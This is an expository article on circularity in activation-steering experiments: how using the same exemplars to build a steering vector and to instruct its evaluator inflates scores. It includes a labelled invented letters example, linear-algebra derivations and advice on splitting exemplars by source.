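# Circularity when the same examples define and score a steering target

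## What it means to steer toward a set of examples and score the result

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it generates text. Researchers compute this steering vector from examples of what they want, such as refusals, formal prose or one person's letters. To check whether the steered text is closer to the target, they use an evaluator, which can be another language model, a trained classifier, a similarity measure or a human reader. Where nobody can describe the target well, the evaluator also has to rely on examples, often the same ones. A good score may then reflect little more than the fact that the vector and the score came from the same examples.

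### Activations, steering vectors and steering strength

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Qwen3-4B, the small open model that Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) used in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each activation. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), many traits people have names for, such as truthfulness or sentiment, correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Moving the activations along such a direction can change the trait in the output without changing the model's parameters.

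To find a direction, an experimenter runs two sets of texts through the model: exemplars, which are texts offered as instances of the target, and comparison texts that lack it. An exemplar matched with a comparison text makes a contrastive pair. A popular recipe, which Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compare with its rivals, is the mean difference over the pairs:

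$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation of the *i*-th example at a chosen layer, $h_i^{-}$ is the activation of its comparison text, and $N$ is the number of pairs. A text has many tokens, so each method first has to reduce it to a single activation. Popp and colleagues average over the tokens, while *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) uses only the last token.

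If every text belongs to exactly one pair, the mean of the differences equals the difference of the two group means, so pairing the texts does not change the result. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (2024) uses no pairs and subtracts the mean of all other styles from the mean of one. Matching matters because it determines which comparison texts are included. If a comparison text is on the same subject as the exemplar, the subject roughly cancels out of the difference; otherwise it remains. For this reason, Popp and colleagues contrasted each scientist's abstracts with neutral abstracts that the model itself had written for the same papers.

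During generation, the experimenter replaces each activation $h$ at the chosen layer with $h + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the steering strength. Suppose the first of the 2,560 numbers in an activation averages 0.8 over the exemplars and 0.3 over the comparison texts. The first entry of $v$ is then 0.5, and a strength of 2 adds 1.0 to the first number in each activation.

According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), too low a strength fails to change the behaviour meaningfully, too high a strength can damage the text, and people currently tune it ad hoc. The traditional method is a grid search, which generates complete outputs at each candidate strength and compares them. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes this as exhaustive and resource-intensive. The comparison requires a human or automated evaluator, so an evaluator is involved in building the system as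 well as scoring it.

Im and Li prove that, of all fixed vectors, the mean difference minimises the average squared distance between a shifted comparison activation and the exemplar activation it is paired with, just as the mean of a set of numbers minimises the average squared distance to them. This guarantees the best fit to the texts used, including their accidental features, but not that the two groups differ in the way the experimenter intended. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that in multiple-choice tests a vector's effect often depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though they had balanced the letters when extracting the vector. They concluded that in many cases the vector may not correspond to the intended concept.

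### Targets that exist only as examples

Much steering research starts from a written description of the target. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) began with a list of concept descriptions, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, had a language model write example texts for each concept, and had a judge rate from 0 to 2 how well the steered response incorporated it. The vector and the judge can share a source even when the target is written down. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the judge works from the same human-written description that seeded the contrastive pairs, and its score goes back to the optimiser. But anyone can check the judge's score against a written description and overrule it if, for example, a response that never mentions the Golden Gate Bridge gets full marks.

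Some targets have no such sentence. In *The Steering Budget*, Rajendran (2026) describes a film editor who keeps one take in ten but cannot write down the rule, and writes that the "specification lives in the examples themselves". The paper's experiments use images and crystal structures, so only the general point applies to prose. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) treat authorship the same way in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*. Their system rewrites a source text in the style of a target author, and its only information about that author is an example of the author's writing.

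Instead of steering, one could ask a model to describe the author's style and then prompt it with the description. Tran and colleagues tried two published methods that do this on Reddit posts. With Qwen3-4B, the methods scored 0.527 and 0.533 on StyleCAV, a similarity measure meant to separate style from topic, while steering scored 0.678. On a second measure, LUAR, steering led by only about 0.01. Descriptions therefore probably lose something, though how much depends on the measure. Both measures score similarity to the exemplar, so using them to compare the methods already assumes that the exemplar is the standard.

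Without a description, the usual outside check is missing. If a judge rates a steered letter as a good likeness and a reader disagrees, the only evidence for either judgment is the writer's own letters.

Inspecting the vector cannot show whether steering worked either. Popp and colleagues compared vectors computed by the mean difference with vectors predicted by a trained network. The two were nearly at right angles (average cosine similarity between −0.03 and −0.05), yet outputs under both did about equally well with an authorship classifier, at 34.5% and 35.0%. They infer that no particular direction is required and that only scores on the output can validate a method. Their evidence is weaker than these scores suggest, because unsteered text scored 31.0% on the same 203 test abstracts, so the two kinds of vector gained only about seven and eight abstracts respectively. A general shift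 toward human-written prose might produce gains of that size, and Popp and colleagues concede that they ran no control to exclude this for the predicted vectors. Still, nobody has a correct vector to compare against, so validation depends entirely on how the output is evaluated.

### An invented example: sixty letters

The following example and its numbers are invented to illustrate the logic. An experimenter wants a model to write in the style of one letter-writer and has 60 of her letters. They come from 12 correspondences of five letters each, and letters from the same correspondence share names, old jokes and unfinished business. Each letter is paired with one by somebody else on the same subject, which makes 60 contrastive pairs. The experimenter also has 40 writing prompts (decline an invitation, report a death in the family), 14 candidate steering strengths, and a judge. The judge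 is a language model that receives a few sample letters and a steered text, then scores how closely the styles match.

In the lazy procedure, the experimenter builds the vector from all 60 pairs and takes the judge's sample letters from the same 60. The model answers all 40 prompts at each of the 14 strengths, producing 560 texts, and the experimenter reports the highest of the 14 average scores.

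### Evaluators that rely on exemplars

A judge shown reference texts is the simplest evaluator to set up. Tran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the target exemplar and two candidate rewrites, and asked it to give reasons based on named stylistic dimensions and then choose the candidate that matched the exemplar better.

Scoring with a trained classifier takes more work. Popp and colleagues trained an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector, to tell scientific authors apart. They find a new abstract's three nearest neighbours in a database of abstracts by known authors and assign it to the majority author. This method identified the right author for 53.2% of real abstracts, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. It still scored 31.0% on abstracts that the language model wrote with no information about the author, because authors write about their own topics and the classifier picks up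 topic along with style. Popp and colleagues therefore use the score only to rank methods.

Embedding similarity needs no classifier. The method uses an encoder to turn each exemplar into a vector (its embedding), averages these vectors, and measures the angle between the average and the embedding of the steered text. When an author has several short texts, Tran and colleagues instead join them into one long exemplar and embed that.

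Human readers can judge rewrites from the same materials as the model judge. In a study on Reddit posts, Tran and colleagues showed annotators the target exemplar and two rewrites, one steered and one from a trained rival system. The annotators preferred the steered rewrite in 114 judgments and the rival's in 71, with 25 ties. GPT-4.1 also preferred the steered rewrites. This agreement suggests that the judge reads the exemplar much as people do, but it is weaker evidence that the rewrites resemble the author's writing in general, because the annotators and GPT-4.1 both saw the same exemplar that was used to build the vector.

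### Where data and evaluators enter the pipeline

A steering experiment can use exemplars, prompts or an evaluator at five points. The right-hand column shows the lazy procedure, modified so that the experimenter also uses the judge to pick the layer.

| Step | What enters | The letters example |
|---|---|---|
| Building the vector | Exemplars and comparison texts (the build set) | All 60 pairs |
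| Filtering | A criterion for keeping some layers, texts or candidate directions | The layer that the judge scores highest |
| Tuning the strength | Tuning prompts and, usually, an evaluator | 40 prompts, 14 strengths, the judge |
| Instructing the evaluator | Exemplars that train it or that it is shown (the reference set) | A few of the same 60 letters |
| Scoring | Scoring prompts and an evaluator | The same 40 prompts, the same judge |

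Building a steering vector often involves using a model to write comparison texts. Tran and colleagues had the steered model rewrite the exemplar, reversing one aspect of style at a time. They acknowledge that part of the structure they found in the vectors could come from the model that did the rewriting rather than from the exemplar's author.

Filtering is easy to overlook because it looks like part of the construction. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), a judge decides whether the interpretation of each candidate direction is relevant to the positive dataset. The paper fairly describes this as a component of the method and not a selection among results, but the filter still uses information about the exemplars and a judge's opinion. Tran and colleagues considered seven aspects of style and kept the four that scored highest on development data under StyleCAV, which is also one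 of the measures in their final results.

Im and Li tuned the steering strength by trying six values from 0.5 to 3 on a validation set, then reported results on a separate test set. Choosing the strength on the test data "would inflate the results" (*Playing Devil's Advocate*, 2026). Even when the prompts are separate, the same evaluator can be used for both tuning and testing. In *ORBIT* (2026), GPT-4o-Mini scores coherence while the strength is being adjusted and later supplies the main results. The link is loose because coherence is not the target, and a second judge from another model family broadly agreed with the first (a correlation of 0.775 on target scores). Tuning can also be done without any evaluator of the target. Tran and colleagues run a search for each input that favours the highest strength that does not make the text repetitive or push the model's word probabilities too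 far from their unsteered values, without measuring style.

The reference set can be the same as the build set, and this can be easy to miss. Popp and colleagues test on authors whom neither the models nor the classifier saw in training. For each of these authors, the classifier's database holds three abstracts, the same three used to build the steering vector. Popp and colleagues mention this in half a sentence in an appendix.

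### Circularity and its three forms

Circularity is a dependence between these points that would raise the score even if the output came no closer to the target. Sharing examples between them does not necessarily inflate the score. Even if the score is inflated, the steering may still have moved the output toward the target, though by less than the score suggests.

Not every evaluator error is circular. The classifier of Popp and colleagues counts topic as style, but it does this for unsteered text too, so comparing against the unsteered score removes much of the error. An error becomes circular when building or tuning the steering method pushes the output toward whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards.

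The lazy procedure with the letters can be circular in three ways. Exemplar leakage is overlap between the build set and the reference set that raises the score. For example, the vector may pick up a favourite subject from the same letters from which the judge learns to look for it. Selection optimism is the upward bias that arises when the experimenter picks the best of several noisy scores and reports it from the same data used to pick it. With 14 strengths, the best one probably won partly by luck on those 40 prompts. Evaluator exploitation is the choice of settings that score well because of a systematic error in the evaluator. If the judge mistakes long sentences for the writer's manner, the strength that produces the longest sentences will have an advantage, even on new prompts.

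## How shared examples raise the score of a steering vector

Neuroscientists have closely studied an error similar to exemplar leakage, and have demonstrated it on simulated data whose true effects they knew. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned that selecting among noisy measurements can make an otherwise appropriate analysis circular. Their argument applies to steering with little change, and in a simplified setting a few lines of algebra give the size of the error.

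### Double dipping in brain imaging

A brain scanner records a signal from each of many small cubes of tissue, called voxels. Researchers often search the voxels for a region that responds more strongly to one condition than to another, then analyse that region in detail. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call using the same recordings for both steps "double dipping". They say this reuse distorts a result if the result would still depend on how the researchers selected the data when there is no real effect.

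In one demonstration, they simulated a scan of 18,000 voxels under four conditions, A to D. They made a block of 100 voxels respond equally to A and B and not at all to C and D, and added noise everywhere. Then they searched for voxels with a stronger signal under A than under D, with a strict correction for the number of tests. The search found the right block, apart from some voxels at its edge. They then used the same data to compare A with B inside the region they had found. The true difference was zero, but the comparison was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, when a valid test would give about five.

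The error came from voxels at the edge of the region. Some were included because noise raised their signal under A, and others were left out because noise lowered it. The region therefore had an excess of upward noise under A but not under B, because noise under B did not affect the selection. The distortion disappeared when the researchers used independent data to define the region.

A second demonstration, like many steering experiments, ends in an accuracy score. Kriegeskorte and colleagues took real brain recordings of people judging pictures and selected the voxels that differed between any two conditions. They trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the task and the category of the pictured object with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Random numbers put through the same analysis gave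 equivalent results. Splitting the runs did not prevent this because the voxels had been chosen using all of them. After the researchers corrected the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the category, which was still significant. Only the category score had reflected a real effect, but nobody could have known this from the original scores because they were so similar.

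Of 134 brain-imaging papers in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one such analysis, though Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think all of those papers' main claims were wrong. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to the blanket rule that using data twice invalidates an inference, and the condition about selection already accounts for part of that objection. Each case of reuse needs its own check, which for steering is whether the score would still depend on the build set if the exemplars and comparison texts did not really differ.

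### The same noise in the vector and the evaluator

Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat weighting as a continuous form of selection, and a steering vector is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. If the evaluator learned from the build set what the target looks like, its scores depend on the same examples used to compute the vector. This circularity is harder to notice in steering because the evaluator scores text generated after the experimenter computed the vector.

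Suppose the evaluator works in the same space of activations as the vector. It has its own direction $w$, a mean difference like the steering vector $v$, and gives a higher score the further an activation lies along $w$. Each side has $n$ texts and each activation has $d$ numbers. Each number varies from text to text with variance $s^2$, independently of the others. The true difference between the two group means is a vector $\mu$ of length $m$. Then

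$$v = \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad w = \mu + \eta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are the errors that come from having only $n$ texts on each side. The mean of $n$ texts has variance $s^2/n$ in each dimension, and the difference between two such means has variance $2s^2/n$. Summed over $d$ dimensions, the squared length of each error is about $2s^2d/n$.

If the vector and the evaluator use the same texts, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are identical, so $v = w$ and their cosine is 1. This holds even when $m = 0$, meaning that the exemplars differ from the comparison texts only by chance. The evaluator then gives a high score to a vector that is only noise, because its own direction is the same noise.

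If they use disjoint texts, the two errors are independent. In a space of many dimensions, independent random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to $\mu$, so only the true difference contributes to the dot product:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert} \approx \frac{m^2}{m^2 + 2s^2d/n}$$

The cosine is zero when $m = 0$, as it should be. If $d = 1000$, $s = 1$ and $m = 5$, then with 30 texts on each side, $2s^2d/n$ is 66.7 and the cosine is 25/91.7, or about 0.27. With 300 texts on each side, the cosine is 25/31.7, or about 0.79.

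The cosine between $v$ and the true direction $\mu$ measures how good the vector is. It equals $m/\sqrt{m^2 + 2s^2d/n}$, which is about 0.52 for 30 texts on each side. The clean score of 0.27 understates how well the vector matches $\mu$ because the evaluator's direction is noisy too, which makes the score roughly 0.52 times 0.52. If the evaluator had 300 fresh texts on each side while the vector kept its 30, the clean score would rise to 0.46 without any change in the vector.

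| Texts on each side | Cosine, same texts | Cosine, disjoint texts | Cosine of the vector with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 1,500 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Adding $\lambda v$ to an activation moves it along $w$, and so raises its score, in proportion to $\lambda\, v \cdot w$. At a strength of 1 with 30 texts, $v \cdot w$ averages 25 for disjoint texts and 91.7 for shared ones, so nearly three quarters of the rise under the shared evaluator comes from noise.

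Even partial overlap can raise the score. If the evaluator's direction in the letters example comes from 5 of the 60 pairs and the true difference is zero, the cosine is $\sqrt{5/60}$, or about 0.29. This is slightly more than the 0.27 that a real difference produced under clean scoring with 30 texts.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) uses this kind of linear evaluator as an additional measure of success. It trains linear classifiers on activations to predict whether a behaviour is present, then applies them to the steered model's last-layer activations. If the vector and the classifiers come from the same texts, the derivation applies almost directly, except for the effect of the layers between where the model is steered and where its activations are measured.

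*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computes emotion directions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. When the directions for two emotions came from all ten speakers, about a third of their apparent similarity was due to the shared voices. When the speakers were split into disjoint halves, the anger direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other and 0.60 with the surprise direction. The happiness direction had a cosine of 0.60 with its counterpart and 0.59 with the surprise direction. If the evaluator had been computed from the same recordings as the vector, anger and happiness would each have matched perfectly, and the score would not have shown how hard they are to tell apart from surprise.

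### How overlap works through text

Most evaluators of writing read the steered model's text with a separate network and have no access to its activations. The vector enters at one layer and affects the text only by changing which words the model chooses. Much of the noise in $v$ probably doesn't change the words in a way the evaluator can detect, so the perfect cosine of the shared case does not carry over. Leakage through text can occur only if the exemplars have an accidental feature that the vector can add to the text and the evaluator can recognise there.

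Suppose the letter-writer wrote many of her 60 letters during a postal strike and opened them by complaining about the post. The comparison letters cover the same subjects but come from other years, so pairing does not cancel the complaints. The vector therefore makes words about late post more likely. When asked to decline an invitation, the steered model begins by complaining about a delayed letter. Two of the judge's sample letters begin the same way, and the judge counts this as a similarity. Someone who knew her letters from other years would not see this habit in them. Names, recurring jokes, favourite phrases and the length of the letters can leak in the same way.

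A language-model judge has the references in its context while it grades, so it can match words directly. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested this in a related task, judging how relevant a passage is to a search query. The judges showed some grasp of meaning, but word overlap with the query still strongly influenced their scores. Passage length also affected the scores when the content stayed the same. A sample letter is similar to the query because the judge has it in context while reading another text, but nobody has shown that the effect is equally large for style.

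Leaving out the references might avoid this, but *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that reference answers make judges' scores more accurate. If the target is an unknown letter-writer, a judge without references would have no basis for its scores. Judges can also struggle when overlap is low, as *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found when it tested nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters as judges of summaries.

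With a trained classifier, leakage works through whatever the classifier uses to tell authors apart, often including topic. To check their nearest-neighbour classifier, Popp and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model the target author's examples and had it write abstracts for papers by other authors. The classifier assigned these abstracts to the target author in 0.3% of cases, which is no better than random guessing. Popp and colleagues could not tell whether the classifier cannot recognise an author away from her usual topics or the model could not carry her style to a new one.

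A vector that carries an author's topics might therefore gain a lot under such a classifier, but only if the prompt leaves the topic open. In the main tests of Popp and colleagues, the prompt is an outline of the target author's own paper, so the output is on one of her topics even without steering. They also tried vectors built without matching topics, which they say keep some content. On the validation abstracts, these scored 34.0%, and vectors from their own method scored 36.0%. The difference is about four abstracts, too few to rank the methods, but it gives no sign that leftover topic content raised the score. The letters experiment would be more vulnerable to this effect, because prompts such as "decline an invitation" leave the subject much more open.

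The clearest example of copying involves scores based on embeddings, though it comes from prompting, not steering. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, chose 100 Amazon reviewers with consistent styles and six reviews by each, split into two groups of three. Six language models each received one group at a time and wrote a new review about a different kind of product. An authorship encoder then measured the distance between the new review and the three reviews the model had read. By this measure, 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's reviews were close enough to pass as the target author's, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus in second place.

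Gupta and Ishihara then looked for repeated sentences. Under the simpler of their two prompts, Gemini's reviews contained 743 exact matches with the reviews it had read, compared with 58 between the two groups of genuine reviews by the same people. Telling Gemini not to copy reduced its count only to 690. Gupta and Ishihara concluded that similarity scores alone cannot show how good an imitation is.

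The 58 matches also matter because people repeat themselves, so a good imitation should probably repeat some of their phrases too. The other five models mostly reused phrases less than the reviewers did. Repetition becomes leakage when it raises the score by matching something specific to the shared examples rather than the reviewer's writing in general. Scoring each new review against the reviewer's other three reviews would have helped to distinguish leakage from ordinary repetition. Gupta and Ishihara had those reviews, but used them only to measure how much people repeat themselves.

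Length can affect embedding scores even without copying. Tran and colleagues found that a rival system, TinyStyler, produced texts 2.3 to 4.4 times as long as the source on their short-form tasks. They point out that longer texts give an embedding model more stylistic signal to match, so TinyStyler's scores are hard to compare with those of systems that keep the original length. If the exemplars are longer than the comparison texts, a steering vector may also pick up length, which may account for some of its gain.

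### How much steering copies

A model can copy much less from a steering vector than from a prompt. With three reviews in its prompt, a model can reproduce a sentence from them word for word. A steering vector is a few thousand numbers, usually averages over many words, and the model adds the same numbers at every position. The vector can make a subject or a turn of phrase more likely, but it is unlikely to hold a whole sentence. Popp and colleagues draw a similar contrast between their fine-tuned model, which reads the examples and can copy their phrasing, and their network that predicts model weights from embeddings of the examples.

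Tran and colleagues' overlap figures fit this. On Reddit posts with a small Llama model, prompting the model to imitate the exemplar gave a LUAR similarity of 0.849, and steering gave 0.656. But the prompted texts also scored 0.591 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a text shares with the exemplar in the same order, while the steered texts scored 0.039. Tran and colleagues set the prompting results aside as copying. Their steered texts had the lowest overlap of any method on the Reddit posts and on tweets, but not on longer posts, where steering the same Llama model gave 0.114 and several other methods scored about the same or lower.

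These figures make word-for-word copying an unlikely explanation for the steering scores on short texts. Subtler similarities to the shared examples, such as sentence length, punctuation or general subject, could still raise the scores, and ROUGE-L barely detects them. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (2026) likewise reports overlap with the author's training texts alongside its style scores, as a warning sign of memorisation.

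No published steering experiment appears to measure exemplar leakage directly. Such an experiment would score the same steered texts twice, once against the exemplars that built the vector and once against other texts by the same author. The leakage would be the amount by which the first score exceeded the second, apart from chance differences between the two sets of references. Popp and colleagues suggest a similar test, comparing vectors from disjoint sets of one author's texts with vectors from different authors, but they leave it to future work. The algebra and similar cases in prompting and speech support the mechanism well, but the size of its effect in steered prose is unknown.

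### When overlap does little harm

In the linear setting, the accidental features of the exemplars average out if there are enough texts. The noise term $2s^2d/n$ must be small compared with $m^2$, so $n$ must be much larger than $2s^2d/m^2$, which is 80 texts on each side with the numbers above. With 1,500 texts on each side, the disjoint cosine is 0.95, and sharing the texts would overstate it by only 0.05.

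*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that as the number of contrastive examples grew, the raw difference between the two sides shrank, but steering improved. The formula predicts both. The length of $v$ is about $\sqrt{m^2 + 2s^2d/n}$. In the worked example, it falls from 9.6 with 30 texts to 5.6 with 300 as the noise shrinks, and the direction of $v$ gets closer to the true one.

Author-style experiments rarely have that many texts. Popp and colleagues have three abstracts per author, and Tran and colleagues have a single exemplar. With three texts on each side, the worked example gives a disjoint cosine of 0.04, which is hard to tell from zero. The texts counted must also be independent. If a joke runs through all five letters of a correspondence, it averages out across the 60 letters as if there were only 12 texts. A feature that all the letters happen to share, such as a single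 recipient or year, does not average out at all, and new letters from the same source would share it too.

A small reference set inside a very large build set is less of a problem. If the judge sees 5 of the 6,000 letters used to build the vector, those 5 barely affect it. When there is no true difference, the cosine in the linear setting falls from 0.29 to 0.03.

A large pretrained judge learned about style from an enormous range of text, but this protects its score from the influence of a few dozen letters only to the extent that it relies on that earlier training. For a famous author whose books were in the training data, it may be able to judge a likeness without any exemplars, and then the build set has no special influence on the score. For a private letter-writer, the judge has learned in general what kinds of things count as style, but it can learn what this writer does only from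 the sample letters. If those letters complain about the post, a capable judge will pick that up too. A stronger judge may even pick up more of the accidental features than a weak one, along with more of the real ones.

Reporting only comparisons, as some experimenters do, does not reliably remove leakage. Subtracting the unsteered score leaves it in place, because the unsteered text was produced without the exemplars and gains nothing from the overlap. Comparing two methods that use the same exemplars works only if both pick up accidental features to the same degree. In the study by Gupta and Ishihara, all the models received the same reviews, and the one that copied them ranked first.

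## Holding out examples: how to split them and what the split leaves unsolved

The obvious fix for exemplar leakage is to build the vector from some exemplars and give the evaluator others. In the linear example, this reduced the cosine for a pure-noise vector from 1 to 0. That result assumed that texts vary independently, but real writing usually comes in batches, and texts from the same batch share incidental features.

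### Splitting by source

Suppose the experimenter splits the 60 letters at random, ignoring which of the 12 correspondences each belongs to, and puts 30 in the build set, 15 in the judge's reference set for tuning, and 15 in its reference set for the final score. On average, nine of the 12 correspondences will then have letters in both the build set and the final reference set. If one correspondence is about a lawsuit against a neighbour, the vector may make the model bring up neighbours, and the judge's reference letters may mention the same neighbour, even though no letter is in both sets.

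In the linear setting, suppose the correspondence accounts for a fifth of the variance in the differences between paired letters, and the individual letter accounts for the rest. If the letters are split at random, the cosine between the vector and a direction computed from the final references averages about 0.22 even when the writer does not differ from other people. The real difference in the earlier example would score 0.21 with independent letters and sets of these sizes. If the experimenter instead keeps each correspondence whole when splitting, the cosine averages zero for a writer who does not differ.

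So the experimenter should split by source, meaning any group of exemplars likely to share accidents. For the letters, that gives the following division:

| Correspondences | Letters | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | Building the vector, together with their 30 comparison letters |
| 3 | 15 | The judge's sample letters while the experimenter chooses the strength |
| 3 | 15 | The judge's sample letters for the final score |

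The judge needs different letters for tuning and for the final score because tuning favours whatever suits the letters used for it. If those letters happen to be unusually sad, the experimenter may choose a steering strength that makes the output sad, and that output would score well again if the same letters were used for the final score.

Splitting by correspondence does not always keep related letters together. If a postal strike fills the letters of one winter, and those letters belong to six correspondences, the split leaves letters about the strike on both sides. The experimenter should then keep that winter's letters together. Letters on the same subject may also need to stay together, especially with a classifier that relies on topic. Sometimes date, subject and correspondence overlap so much that no split can keep all three kinds of group intact. The experimenter then has to group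 by the one whose incidental similarities the evaluator would most easily detect, and report that the other similarities remain across the split.

Each comparison letter stays with the exemplar it matches. The experimenter should use only the build and tuning letters to choose a layer or filter texts. The experimenter should fix the split before generating any text, because trying several splits and reporting the best one reintroduces selection optimism.

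### Held-out prompts are not held-out exemplars

Testing on new prompts shows whether the steering works on requests that weren't used in tuning, but it doesn't show whether the evaluator and the vector share examples. An experimenter could write 1,000 new prompts for the letter-writer and still use a judge that looks for the same postal complaints that are in the build set.

The author-style experiments described so far hold out only prompts. Tran and colleagues score new outputs against the same exemplars they used to build the vector, and Popp and colleagues do the same for authors outside the training set.

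This habit may come from research on multiple-choice questions, where the distinction hardly matters. Each question with its two possible answers is both a prompt and a contrastive pair, so holding out questions holds out both. The score is the model's preference for one answer, so no evaluator needs examples of the target. When an evaluator does need reference examples, the experimenter has to split those separately.

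### When there are few exemplars

Holding out examples makes the score less biased, but it also makes the vector worse because fewer examples are left to build it. In the linear example, cutting the build set from 60 pairs to 30 lowers the vector's cosine with the true direction from 0.65 to 0.52.

How much worse depends on how quickly vectors stabilise as examples are added. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, built vectors for personality traits and safety-related behaviours from different numbers of multiple-choice pairs. They report diminishing returns from about 80 pairs and convergence at around 100. With Llama 3 70B, a vector built from a single pair also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 60% relative to the unsteered model, compared with 9% for five pairs and 8.4% for 89.

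*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives a similar figure. For most of its 36 datasets, the vector computed from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector computed from 500. Some of this agreement comes from overlap, because the 100 pairs were drawn from the same 500. In the linear setting, a cosine of 0.90 measured this way corresponds to about 0.85 against 500 fresh pairs. The correction is small, but neither figure transfers directly to letters that share correspondences, because the datasets consisted of short questions about named behaviours.

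Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost data by rotating the roles of the groups. The experimenter divides the 12 correspondences into four blocks of three. In each round, the experimenter builds the vector from two blocks, takes the tuning references from another and takes the final references from the remaining one. After four rounds, each block has supplied the final references once, and the experimenter averages the four results.

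Each round produces a different vector, so the average score describes the procedure rather than any one vector. An experimenter who then builds a vector from all 60 letters for actual use has no held-out score for it. The average probably understates that vector's quality, since it was built from twice as many letters. In the linear example, vectors have an average length of 9.6 when built from 30 pairs and 7.6 when built from 60, so with the same multiplier the 60-pair vector would push the activations less far. Rescaling the vectors to a common length avoids this, and Tan and colleagues did so when they compared vectors built from different versions of a dataset.

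Leaving one source out extends the rotation to 12 rounds. In each round, ten correspondences build the vector, one supplies the tuning references and one supplies the final references. The build set now has 50 letters, but individual rounds will be noisy because each final score depends on five letters to one person. The spread across rounds is still useful, because a sharp drop in score for one correspondence suggests that she wrote differently there, or that the others share something it lacks.

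With only ten exemplars, what the experimenter can claim depends on where the exemplars came from. If all ten come from one correspondence, the held-out letters always share a source with the rest, so a good score shows only that the output resembles letters from that correspondence. If each comes from a different correspondence, the experimenter can fix the strength without consulting the judge, then build the direction from nine letters and score against the tenth, repeating this until each letter has been held out once. In the linear example, the average cosine would be about 0.035, and chance alone would typically move it about 0.014 either way. That is some evidence that the ten letters share a direction, but far too little to compare two steering methods or choose between strengths.

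If the claim is about the method, many writers with a few texts each are easier to work with than one such writer. Popp and colleagues had exactly four papers for each of 328 authors outside training, three as examples and one as the test. They could have built the vector from two of the examples, scored the output against the third, and repeated this until each example had been held out once. Each author's scores would be noisy, but the average of all 984 scores would be much steadier. The test paper's real abstract could not be the reference, because it describes the same research as the output and would match it on content.

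### Features that every exemplar shares

Suppose all 60 letters come from one published edition, whose editor replaced the writer's dashes with semicolons. The comparison letters come from archives and keep their original punctuation. The vector will make semicolons more likely, and a judge shown other letters from the edition will count semicolons in favour of the output. Splitting by correspondence, date or subject does not prevent this, because the editor worked on every letter.

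To put this into the linear setting, let $b$ be the shift in the activations that the accidental feature causes, at right angles to the true difference $\mu$. The vector and the evaluator's direction come from disjoint exemplars, so their noise terms are still independent, but both contain $b$:

$$v = \mu + b + \varepsilon, \qquad w = \mu + b + \eta.$$

Writing $\beta$ for the length of $b$, the held-out cosine becomes

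$$\cos(v, w) \approx \frac{m^2 + \beta^2}{m^2 + \beta^2 + 2s^2d/n},$$

while the vector's cosine with the true direction is $m/\sqrt{m^2 + \beta^2 + 2s^2d/n}$. The accident raises the held-out score and makes the vector worse. The table uses the earlier numbers and gives $b$ the same length as $\mu$, so $m = \beta = 5$.

| Texts on each side | Held-out score without $b$ | Held-out score with $b$ | Cosine with the true direction, without $b$ | Cosine with the true direction, with $b$ |
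|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 1,500 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

Adding exemplars does not remove the editor's punctuation, $b$, because averaging reduces only the noise. With 1,500 texts, the held-out score is nearly perfect, but half of the vector's squared length along $\mu$ and $b$ still comes from the punctuation. If the writer did not differ from other people at all, 30 texts with the same $b$ would give a held-out score of 0.27, the same score a real difference would give without $b$.

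A shared feature can also come from the comparison texts. If a language model wrote all of them, every pair contrasts human prose with machine prose as well as this writer with others. New letters by the same writer are also human prose, so testing on them cannot separate the two contrasts.

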